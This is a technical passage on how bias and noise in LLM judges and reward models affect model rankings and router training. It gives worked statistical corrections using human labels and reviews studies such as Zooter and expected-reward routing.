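A scorer can be wrong on many single comparisons and still rank models well. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested reward models on human votes between 20 models. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of the votes, but its ranking of the models correlated at 0.84 with the human ranking. Eurus-RM-7B agreed with 62.0% of the votes, but its ranking correlated at only 0.52. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably picks the longer answer, agreed with 59.8% and its ranking correlated at 0.29. The errors of a rule like that favour the same wordy models every time, so they don't cancel out.

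The pass-rate formula from the previous section shows what has to hold for errors to cancel. Let $p$ be a model's true win rate, $\tau$ the share of its wins that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of its losses that the judge mistakes for wins. The measured win rate is

$$s = \tau p + f(1 - p) = f + (\tau - f)\,p.$$

Let $\tau$ be the probability that the judge prefers a model's response when it is better than the opponent's, and $f$ the probability when it is worse. If $\tau$ and $f$ are the same for every model, and $\tau$ is larger than $f$, a higher true win rate always produces a higher measured one. With $\tau = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, true win rates of 60% and 50% are measured as 60% and 55%. The judge is wrong about a quarter of the time but still ranks the two models correctly. If $f$ is 0.45 for the weaker model alone, its measured win rate rises to 62.5%, and it ranks above the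 stronger model.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* finds that a judge that treats all models alike can still rank them wrongly when answers have more than two levels of quality. Suppose answers are truly worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the judge gives them 0.2, 1.6 and 1.8 on average, whichever model wrote them. A model whose answers are all worth 1 point has a measured average of 1.6. A model with 55% of its answers worth 2 points and 45% worth 0 has a higher true average, 1.1, but a measured average of 1.08. The judge ranks the first model higher because it overrates middling answers.

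A judge can even reverse a ranking completely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for questions with two possible answers, where the judge's own answers serve as the key. Suppose the judge gets 70 out of 100 questions right, model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. A matches the key on 90 questions, the 70 that it and the judge both get right and the 20 that they both get wrong. B matches it on only 80, because the 20 questions that B gets right and the judge gets wrong count as mistakes, so the weaker model ranks first.

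The proof assumes that the models are right wherever the judge is right. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to a multiple-choice exam as the answer key to grade ten leading models. The key was 79% correct, and the ranking changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still overrate or underrate a model by up to 15 points. In the worst case, it can therefore reverse the ranking of two models whose true scores differ by almost 30 points.

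A small bias can reverse the ranking when models are close. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 marketing professionals make 11,012 comparisons between 16 models' ideas for brands. The top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time, a gap of 0.45 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The bias of 0.5 in the invented example would be enough to put the bottom model first. Rankings from three judge setups correlated weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking.

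### Reward models and judges as rankers

Reward models can rank about as well as much larger judges. In the test by Gera and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, produced the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.83. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o. The weakest of the eight reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, reached 0.64.

Many scorers exaggerated the gaps between models. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to pick it more than 90% of the time. Exaggerating the gaps doesn't change the order of the models, and it can make the order easier to detect with few prompts.

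Biases for or against particular models change the ranking. After correcting for the exaggeration, Gera and colleagues found that most scorers overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th by human votes, but its median rank among the scorers was 38th. Scorers whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56 between the variation in bias and ranking quality.

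The users and the scorers judged answers to different prompts. Gera and colleagues chose prompts similar to those on Chatbot Arena, but some of the disagreement may still come from the difference in prompts rather than from the scorers.

### Changing the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided that problem by having judges decide the same comparisons that people had voted on. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025, covering 33 pairs drawn from nine models. Each battle consists of one request, two anonymous answers and one user's vote. Five judges from three companies compared the answers in both orders, and a battle counted as a tie if a judge's two verdicts conflicted. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting these verdicts. They tested only prompted judges, so their results don't show how stable rankings by trained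 reward models would be.

The table shows each judge's agreement with individual votes, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also compares each judge's ranking of the nine models with the voters' ranking.

| Judge | Agreement with single votes | Rank correlation | Pairs in a different order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
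| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median rank correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than two cheap judges did. The votes record what users liked, so this doesn't mean the larger models are worse at judging correctness. They may have given more weight to accuracy than to presentation, but the study didn't test this.

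With only nine models, random disagreements could have produced any of these correlations. But the judges' preferences between companies were clearly systematic. Compared with the voters, Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points higher, OpenAI's Luna scored them 25 points higher, and Anthropic's Haiku scored them 10 points lower. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

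People without human labels often check a result using a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheap judges on the 23 pairs of models that had a statistically significant winner in the human votes. They counted a judge's conclusion only if it was also statistically significant.

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion, of 23 | Conclusions that match the voters |
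|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, but left conclusions for only 8 of the 23 pairs. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't help, because both made the same single mistake. Without human votes, no one can tell which of these situations applies. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so the result may depend on that setting rather than on the model.

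Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a judge's lower accuracy. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the voters' choice reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas it took 50 or more human votes on eight of them. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reproduce it reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Having only one vote per battle also limits what the study can establish about shared errors. All three cheap judges disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of the battles where none of them called a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A shared bias could explain the gap, but so could votes that most users would disagree with. Suppose 70% of users prefer one answer in each battle. Three judges that always pick that answer would all disagree with a randomly chosen voter 30% of the time, although the rate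 expected under independence is only 2.7%. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require several votes per battle.

Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the three Claude judges' results. They disclose the change and say they hadn't opened the account needed to run that judge. They excluded battles that users called a tie, so the results apply only where the user had a preference.

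### Judges that inverted a search ranking

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a bigger distortion in web search. A ranker orders passages by relevance to a query. The researchers compared seven rankers based on language models with six "oracle" rankings built from people's relevance labels. One oracle followed the labels exactly, and the other five contained deliberate errors. Gemini models then judged the passages, and the researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it ordered its top ten results.

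On 43 queries from a 2019 test set, the exact oracle scored 0.89 by human labels and the best language-model ranker scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle scored 0.86 and the best language-model ranker scored 0.95. The weakest of the seven language-model rankers scored 0.88 with this judge, higher than every oracle.

The judge misordered 42 of the 91 pairs formed by 14 rankings, including one from a simple keyword ranker. This is little better than chance. Among the six oracles alone, it got only 3 of 15 pairs wrong. A judge can therefore order similar systems fairly well but fail when the systems are of different kinds. Likewise, a reward model that correctly orders several sizes of Llama may still misplace a Qwen model among them.

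Part of the inversion comes from the experiment's design. The oracles follow the human labels, including any mistakes in them, so scoring the oracles with the same labels inflates their results. Bias toward machine-written text doesn't seem to be the cause, because the judge's scores for the exact oracle didn't change significantly when the researchers had Gemini rewrite the passages. The judge and the language-model rankers probably assess relevance in similar ways.

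Balog and colleagues also point out that adding systems of very different quality can raise a rank correlation even if the judge can't separate the best systems. This may be one reason many scorers did well on the 63 models in JuStRank, while three of the five judges did worse on nine popular ones. Anyone choosing between two close models should look for evidence from models that are just as close.

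### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels on a random sample of queries can remove a judge's bias from a ranking. In a hypothetical example, a judge compares a small model with a large one on 10,000 queries and gives the small model a 55% win rate. People and the judge then each compare the models on 400 other queries from the same source.

| On the 400 labelled queries | People prefer small | People prefer large |
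|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers small | 144 | 80 |
| Judge prefers large | 40 | 136 |

On these queries, the small model's win rate is 56% according to the judge and 46% according to people. The judge and people disagree on 120 queries, or 30%. The judge overrates the small model by about 10 points, so the simplest correction is to subtract 10 points from 55%, which gives 45%.

To see how precise this is, let $\bar{J}$ be the judge's win rate on the 10,000 queries, and let $\bar{j}$ and $\bar{h}$ be the judge's and the people's win rates on the 400. A general estimate is

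$$\hat{w} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{J} - \bar{j}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses the human labels alone, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the simple correction. Any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate, because the expected value of $\bar{J} - \bar{j}$ is zero.

| Estimate | Small model's win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 46% | ±4.9 points |
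| Simple correction, $\lambda = 1$ | 45% | ±5.4 points |
| Tuned correction, $\lambda = 0.40$ | 45.6% | ±4.5 points |

The simple correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, which have a variance of $0.46 \times 0.54 = 0.248$ per query. The correction depends on the difference between the human and judge verdicts, which is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. They disagree on 30% of queries, so the variance of this difference is $0.30 - 0.10^2 = 0.29$. The 10,000 extra verdicts can't make up for this because the main uncertainty is in the judge's bias, which can be estimated only from the 400 labelled queries. With the same 10-point bias, the simple correction would be more precise than human labels alone only if the verdicts differed on less than about 25% of queries.

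The tuned correction uses the judge only as far as its verdicts track the human ones. With $n = 400$ labelled and $N = 10{,}000$ unlabelled queries, the best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, j)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(j)} = \frac{0.1024}{1.04 \times 0.2464} = 0.40.$$

The covariance is the share of queries on which both prefer the small model, minus the product of the two win rates, which is $0.36 - 0.46 \times 0.56 = 0.1024$. The estimate is then $46 + 0.40 \times (55 - 56) = 45.6$. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes like these, no unbiased estimate from the same data has a lower variance.

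The judge's verdicts alone put the small model ahead, and their margin of error excludes 50%. All three estimates that use the labels favour the large model, but their margins include 50%, so the order is still unsettled. If the true win rate is 45.6%, an 80% chance of excluding 50% would require about 850 labels with the tuned correction, or about 1,000 without the judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate instead. Here, the judge correctly labels 78% of the small model's wins and wrongly labels 37% of its losses as wins. Putting these rates into the earlier formula for $s$ and solving for $p$ gives about 44%. This basic version has a margin of ±11 points because it divides by the difference between the two rates, which magnifies the errors in both. It also doesn't directly use the small model's 46%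 win rate among people on the labelled queries.

Like the earlier bias estimates, all of these corrections need labels for the models being ranked, on a random sample of queries.

### How many labels a judge can save

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. Dorner and colleagues show that even unlimited judge verdicts can't make the human labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

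times their number. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.17, so the factor is about 1.2 and the 400 labels are worth at most about 480.

Their best-known result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. This condition doesn't hold in the example, where the judge agrees with people 70% of the time and the small model scores 46%. The judge still saves far less than half of the labels there, because the general limit depends on the correlation.

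In experiments with yes-or-no scores, Dorner and colleagues found label savings above one half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Continuous scores did slightly better. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability instead of a verdict, the saving also exceeded one half for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. Reward models also give continuous scores, so using the size of the gap between scores might save more labels than counting wins, but these experiments didn't include reward models.

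A judge can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four times the number of labels.

### What a published ranking should disclose

A reader can judge a ranking only if its publisher gives enough detail to estimate the bias as well as the noise:

- The scorer's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether it belongs to the same family as any ranked model. Luna's missing reasoning step would be easy to overlook without this.
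- Where the queries came from, how many answers each model gave to each, and how the publisher handled ties, refusals and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.
- Both mean reward and win rate if a reward model gave the scores, with an explanation of any difference in order.
- How many human labels the publisher collected for this task, who gave them and how the publisher chose the queries. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking judges against task-specific human labels before using them at all.
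- The estimated bias for each model, since one overall agreement figure can hide it.
- Whether the margins of error include uncertainty about the scorer's bias.
- The results from every scorer tried, and any change of plan after the first results came in.
- The individual scores or verdicts, so that others can average them differently. Han and Kim released theirs, as did Gera and colleagues.

A short entry for the invented comparison could read: "The judge gave the small model a 55% win rate on 10,000 queries. After correction with 400 randomly chosen human labels, the estimate is 45.6% ± 4.5 points, so we do not rank either model first."

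## Training a router on reward scores

A ranking puts the models in one order for all queries, but a router has to estimate how well each model will answer a new query before any of them has answered it. The estimate comes from a predictor trained on queries that all the models have already answered. Training removes much of the random error in reward scores, but it can make a bias more harmful.

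### From queries to a routing rule

The usual procedure has six steps, and reward error can enter or grow at each one:

1. Collect queries like those the router will receive. A reward model's biases differ between types of query, so this choice affects which biases the router learns.
2. Sample one or more answers to each query from every model. A single answer may be unusually good or bad for its model.
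3. Score the answers. This adds the reward model's own errors, including any preference for one model's style.
4. Turn the scores into a label for each query, such as the name of the top-scoring model. When two scores are close, a tiny error changes the name.
5. Fit a predictor that estimates the label from the query's text. Errors without a pattern average out over similar queries, but the predictor learns any error that depends on the type of query.
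6. Subtract a price for each model's cost and pick the model with the highest result. If the scores exaggerate the gaps between models, cost counts for too little.

The fifth step has the largest effect. In the earlier invented example, the large model's true lead on coding questions averages 1 point. Suppose a router can recognise coding questions but can't tell one from another. With unbiased scores, it learns this average lead and always picks the large model for coding. Someone who generated both answers and kept the higher-scoring one would lose 0.10 points per question, as calculated earlier.

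If the scorer favours the small model by 2 points on coding questions, the small model appears to lead by 1 point. The router therefore sends it every coding question and loses 1 point per question. Choosing between finished answers loses only about 0.52 points per question, because the large model's answer still scores higher on 29% of the questions.

### Zooter

Zooter, which Lu and colleagues described in 2023, was an early router trained on reward scores. Its six candidate models answered 47,986 training queries, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model called QwenRM scored the answers. The router has only 86 million parameters. It reads a query and gives each candidate model a probability.

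The training label is also a set of probabilities. If model $i$'s answer scores $r_i$, the label gives that model

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the router's output $z(q)$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(z(q),\, p\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical. For the sourdough scores of 1.9 and 1.2, the label gives the 8B model 0.67 and the 70B model 0.33.

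Adding the same offset to every score on a prompt doesn't change the label, because it multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same number. But the label does depend on the scale of the scores. If a reward model doubled every score, the sourdough label would become 0.80 and 0.20, although the order of the answers and the evidence for that order would be the same.

Lu and colleagues compared Zooter with generating all six answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 graded 23 of their 26 tests, and the other three (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval) have checkable answers. A lower mean rank is better.

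| Method | Mean rank | Share of tests with the top result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scored of six, UltraRM | 1.53 | 72% |
| Top-scored of six, QwenRM | 1.58 | 67% |
| WizardLM alone | 1.83 | 25% |
| Zooter | 1.94 | 44% |
| Llama-2-Chat alone | 2.23 | 31% |
| Top-scored of six, Auto-J | 2.25 | 42% |
| Top-scored of six, LLM-Blender | 3.39 | 17% |
| Top-scored of six, OAssistRM | 3.42 | 19% |

Generating extra answers helps only if the scorer is good enough to choose among them. Lu and colleagues call Llama-2-Chat the best single model on average. Generating six answers and picking one with a weak scorer such as OAssistRM did worse than always using Llama-2-Chat, while picking with UltraRM or QwenRM did clearly better.

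Zooter's advantage is less certain. It beats Llama-2-Chat, but WizardLM has a better mean rank than either. On the three tests with checkable answers, WizardLM averages 44.2, compared with 34.2 for Zooter and 40.1 for the best reward model choosing among six answers. Always choosing the best of those six answers would score 75.3. The models had very complementary strengths on these tests, but the reward models couldn't identify the right answers reliably enough to use them.

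### Averaging over tags

Lu and colleagues knew that single scores are noisy, so they mixed each query's scores with an average over similar queries. A separate program gave every training query one or more tags describing its topic or task. For a query with scores $\mathbf{r}_i$ (one per model) and a tag whose queries have average scores $\mathbf{r}_t$, they used

$$\mathbf{r}_i^* = \beta\,\mathbf{r}_i + (1 - \beta)\,\mathbf{r}_t, \qquad \beta = 0.3.$$

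This is the shrinkage formula, with the tag's average as the starting point and $\beta$ as the fraction to keep. Suppose the 70B model leads by 1 point on average across baking questions. The 8B model's 0.7-point win on the sourdough question then becomes a gap of

$$0.3 \times (-0.7) + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.49$$

in the 70B model's favour, and the 8B model's share of the label drops from 0.67 to 0.38.

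A $\beta$ of 0.3 would be right for a gap if its errors were about 1.5 times as large as the true differences between queries with the same tag, since $\sqrt{0.7/0.3} = 1.53$. This is only a rough interpretation, because Lu and colleagues chose $\beta$ by how well the finished router performed, not by how accurate the labels were. They also used the same $\beta$ for every tag, although a tag that covers very similar queries should have a lower value than one that covers a mixture.

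Removing the averaging worsened Zooter's mean rank from 1.97 to 2.34. Using only the tag averages gave 2.06, so most of the useful information was about types of query rather than individual queries. Averaging helped mainly on MT-Bench, where the mean rank fell from 3.25 to 2.50, while on AlpacaEval it stayed at 1.2. Lu and colleagues compared values of $\beta$ on the same tests they used to report results, so the difference between 2.00 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.97 at $\beta = 0.3$ means little.

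Averaging can't correct an error that all the queries with a tag share. If the reward model overrates the small model by 2 points relative to the large one on coding queries, the coding tag's average has the same error. Averaging also weakens real reversals. If the small model is truly better on one unusual query within a tag, the new label will probably favour the large model.

### Expected reward prediction

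Hasanaliyev and colleagues use a simpler method: they train a separate predictor of expected reward for each language model. They took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, maths, instruction following and general chat, and used half for training. Five Llama and Gemma models each answered every prompt 32 times, and the average score became that model's label for the prompt.

An off-the-shelf program turns each prompt $x$ into an embedding $v(x)$, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. The predictor is a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It finds the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

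$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\theta^\top v(x_i) - \widehat{\mathrm{ER}}(x_i)\big)^2 + \kappa\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}(x_i)$ is the average score and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The router then subtracts each model's weighted cost, as in the first section, and picks the highest result.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in average scores on new prompts that the predictions explain. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than guessing the category's average every time. The results for the two Llama models were:

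| Reward model | Language model | All prompts | Coding | Maths | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| OpenAssistant-RM | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GRM-2B-RM | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| GRM-2B-RM | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
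| InternLM-RM | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.15 |

The predictors usually fit better over all prompts than within a category, because some of the variation is between categories. On maths and instructions, the predictors for two of the reward models capture little information beyond the prompt's category.

A good $R^2$ doesn't guarantee good routing. Suppose two models' average scores vary across prompts, partly because some prompts are harder or have a higher offset. This shared part has a variance of 4, and the part specific to each model has a variance of 0.25. A predictor that explains 60% of the shared variance and none of the specific variance has an $R^2$ of $2.4/4.25 = 0.56$ for both models. But it predicts the same gap between them on every prompt, so the router always picks the same model.

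The routing results show that the predictors learned something about the gaps. With all three reward models, the router offered a better trade-off between reward and cost than any fixed model did. It also beat a baseline that randomly shuffled its choices among the prompts. Zooter performed about as well as the router. The strongest baseline was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. The router beat it with OpenAssistant-RM and InternLM-RM, but with GRM-2B-RM the category rule achieved slightly higher reward at one point, at a higher cost. The same reward model made the labels and scored the results, so the results don't establish that users would get better answers.

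A second experiment replaced the reward model with the answer key to MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The candidates were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 235B. The router again beat the fixed models, and this time it also beat Zooter. But it only came close to the category rule, which it had beaten with two of the reward models. MMLU-Pro's categories may be more informative than the four broad ones. Some of the finer pattern in reward scores may also reflect the reward model's biases, such as higher scores for the long answers that certain prompts produce.

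Thirty-two answers per prompt give precise labels, but may be a poor use of a training budget. Suppose we can afford $B$ answers per model and take $k$ for each of $B/k$ prompts. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the fitted predictions is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{u^2 + \sigma^2/k}{B/k} = \frac{k u^2 + \sigma^2}{B},$$

where $u^2$ is the variation between prompts that the predictor can't explain and $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise. This is smallest at $k = 1$. With the earlier figures for the gap, $u^2 = 1.81$ and $\sigma^2 = 1.44$, one answer to each of 64,000 prompts gives about 18 times less variance than 32 answers to each of 2,000. Repeated answers make more sense when prompts are scarce, and in test sets, where we need to know how each model does on a particular prompt.

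### What the win-rate bound guarantees

Choosing the model with the higher expected reward makes most sense if that model also wins most individual comparisons. The bound of Hasanaliyev and colleagues, $1 - e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$, is meant to connect expected reward to win rate. The table compares the bound with the actual win rate when both models' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

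| Lead in expected reward, $\Delta$ | Guaranteed win rate | Win rate with normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 6% | 64% |
| 1σ | 22% | 76% |
| 2σ | 63% | 92% |
| 3σ | 89% | 98% |

The guarantee is 22% at a lead of one standard deviation and reaches 50%, the rate of a coin toss, only at a lead of 1.67 standard deviations. With normal scores, the actual rate at that lead is 88%.

It also applies to the true expected rewards, but a router has only predictions of them. A win here means a higher reward score. If two models are equally good and one leads by one standard deviation only because the scorer is biased toward its style, that model wins 76% of scored comparisons but only half of comparisons by true quality.

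### When the prompt offset cancels

The arbitrary offset in reward scores cancels exactly if all the predictors use the same training prompts and the same penalty, even though each predictor is trained on only one model's scores.

Put the training prompts' embeddings into a matrix $V$ with one row per prompt, and let $\mathbf{r}_A$ be the list of model A's average scores. The ridge coefficients are

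$$\theta_A = (V^\top V + N\kappa I)^{-1} V^\top \mathbf{r}_A.$$

The prediction for a new prompt $x$ is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$v(x)^\top \theta_A = w(x)^\top \mathbf{r}_A, \qquad w(x) = V(V^\top V + N\kappa I)^{-1} v(x).$$

The weights $w(x)$ depend only on the prompts and the penalty, so model B has the same ones. If the reward model adds offsets $\mathbf{c}$ to both models' scores, the predicted gap is

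$$w(x)^\top(\mathbf{r}_A + \mathbf{c}) - w(x)^\top(\mathbf{r}_B + \mathbf{c}) = w(x)^\top(\mathbf{r}_A - \mathbf{r}_B).$$

The offsets cancel however large or irregular they are. They also cancel for a predictor that averages the scores of the nearest training prompts, but they don't necessarily cancel when a separate neural network is trained for each model.

Now suppose somebody adds model C later and trains its predictor on different prompts. Its weights $w'(x)$ and offsets $\mathbf{c}'$ are different, which leaves an error of

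$$w'(x)^\top \mathbf{c}' - w(x)^\top \mathbf{c}$$

in the gap between C and A. For a rough idea of its size, let each predictor average 50 prompts of the relevant type, with offsets that have a standard deviation of 2. The error then has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2/50} = 0.4$, which equals the 70B model's whole lead on the sourdough question. With 1,000 prompts, it falls to 0.09. More prompts won't remove the error if the two sets differ systematically, for example if one has harder coding questions with lower offsets.

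Hasanaliyev and colleagues say their method is easy to extend because a new model needs only one new predictor. A method that trains on pairs of models would need five to add a sixth model, and it predicted wins no better in their tests. But all five of their models answered the same prompts, so their experiments don't test cases where offsets fail to cancel.

The simplest solution is to have the new model answer the original prompts. If those are no longer available, an old model can answer the new prompts. Subtracting the old model's score from the new model's score on each prompt removes the offset before training.

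### Choosing a label

The same scores can produce several kinds of label. Suppose the large model's expected reward is 1.5 and the small model's is 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The table compares this near-tie with a clear lead of 2 points.

| Label | Near-tie: large ahead by 0.1 | Clear lead: large ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only, one answer each | Large 55% of the time, small 45% | Large 99% of the time |
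| Score distribution, from expected rewards | Large 0.52, small 0.48 | Large 0.88, small 0.12 |
| Expected reward | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 2 |
| Win probability | Large 0.55 | Large 0.99 |

A winner-only label records the near-tie as a complete win for one model, and which model wins depends largely on sampling noise. Even with 32 answers per model, the label is wrong 25% of the time. The other labels show that the models are close, although they are also noisy if they come from single answers.

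With many similar queries, a router trained on winner-only labels learns how often each model wins, so it can still work despite noisy labels on near-ties, but it can't learn how large the wins are. If the router can't distinguish the three queries in the earlier comparison of mean reward and win rate, winner-only labels favour the small model by two to one, while score distributions and expected reward both favour the large one. Win probabilities are less noisy than winner-only labels but also omit the size of the wins.

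Winner-only labels can also mislead the router when two candidates are nearly identical. Suppose model A scores highest on 40% of similar queries, while B and C both outscore it on the other 60% and each wins half of those. The router learns win rates of 40%, 30% and 30% and picks A, although both B and C beat it on most of the queries.

Expected reward is usually the best choice when cost matters, because we can subtract a price from it directly. When two models are nearly tied, the router picks the cheaper one. The weakness of expected reward is the offset, which the score distribution avoids. Someone who cares only about how often users get the better answer might prefer win probability.

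*Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several models answer a question correctly. The paper uses "routing noise" to mean models that match the true expert on one query but are worse on similar ones. The method groups queries by meaning and counts each model's correct answers in each group. The label for a query then favours models with high counts in its group, but gives zero to any model that got that query wrong. This resembles Zooter's tag averaging, with automatically generated groups.

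With five candidate models and seven tests, routers trained on these labels averaged 79.8%, compared with 71.3% for winner-only labels. The best single model, a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 77.2%, which is 2.6 points below the first result but above the winner-only one. A simpler rule that breaks ties by each model's accuracy on the whole dataset reached 78.8%. The paper gives different averages for another experiment in its text (84.0%) and its table (85.0%), which is a reason to be cautious about one-point differences.

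Giving zero for a wrong answer requires a reliable answer key. The score is also based on a single attempt, so a model that would be right nine times out of ten gets zero if that attempt is wrong.

Other evidence suggests that the choice among reasonable labels matters less. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of queries, using task scores such as correctness instead of reward-model scores. Zooter's method had the highest average accuracy, 77.01%. A method that looks up the most similar training queries had 76.95%, and the top five differed by only 0.22 points on average. The researchers found no statistically significant differences among the top five in the comparisons they could test.

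All the methods scored far below a perfect choice of model, with the best 10.6 to 29.4 points behind. The researchers attribute this gap to routers mostly learning which models are good overall, not which will succeed on a given query. Noisy labels seem to explain little of it. On one set, replacing each model's single result with the majority result of ten answers lowered the accuracy of a perfect choice only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Using 13 times as many training queries, with a larger text model and more thorough training, raised the scores of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points. These labels had little scorer bias, so better data may matter more for routers that learn from reward models.

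### Noisy labels and uneven rewards

Labels from an answer key can be noisy too. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested routers on queries of which 79% came from multiple-choice tests and 95% had a right-or-wrong result from a single run of each model. It describes whether a 7B model solves a four-way question as "partly a coin toss". This can produce false reversals. Suppose a large model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, a small model knows three quarters of those, or 60% of the total, and both guess when they don't know. Only the small model is right on $0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or nearly 4%, of the questions, always by luck. If the models' guesses vary, repeated runs would show that they are tied on these questions.

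Replacing the answer key with a judge changes what the labels measure. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), judge scores and exact matching differed by 13 points on MMLU and 10.3 points on MedQA, a medical test. Judges gave credit for good explanations, while exact matching counted only the final answer. The paper recommends using exact matching for routing labels where answers are known. A service whose users want explanations might reasonably prefer the judge, as long as the judge isn't just rewarding fluent mistakes.

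Open-ended conversations have no answer key, so Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, trained their router on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10. They tried four judges on 500 answers that people had also rated and kept DeepSeek-V3.1, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with the human ratings. But the answers came from many queries and from models ranging from 0.6 to 80 billion parameters, so the correlation could be high even if the judge is poor at comparing two good answers to one query. For routing, it would be more informative to take the differences in ratings between answers to the same query, and correlate the judge's differences with the human ones.

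Some routers learn by trial and error instead of from fixed labels. The router tries several choices on a query, and training makes the choices with higher rewards more likely. A common method converts each reward into

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where both statistics come from the attempts on that query. Subtracting the mean removes any prompt offset. But dividing by the standard deviation makes a near-tie look like a clear result. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 become −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and so do rewards of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In the first case, the router may be learning from nothing but reward error.

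*ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for these differences. It applies the formula separately to each part of the reward, such as correctness and format, before combining them. It then gives more weight to queries whose rewards vary more, and rescales the results within each dataset so that no dataset dominates training. The resulting router gave exactly correct answers to 48.1% of questions on average across seven tests, compared with 41.4% for an earlier router, Router-R1.

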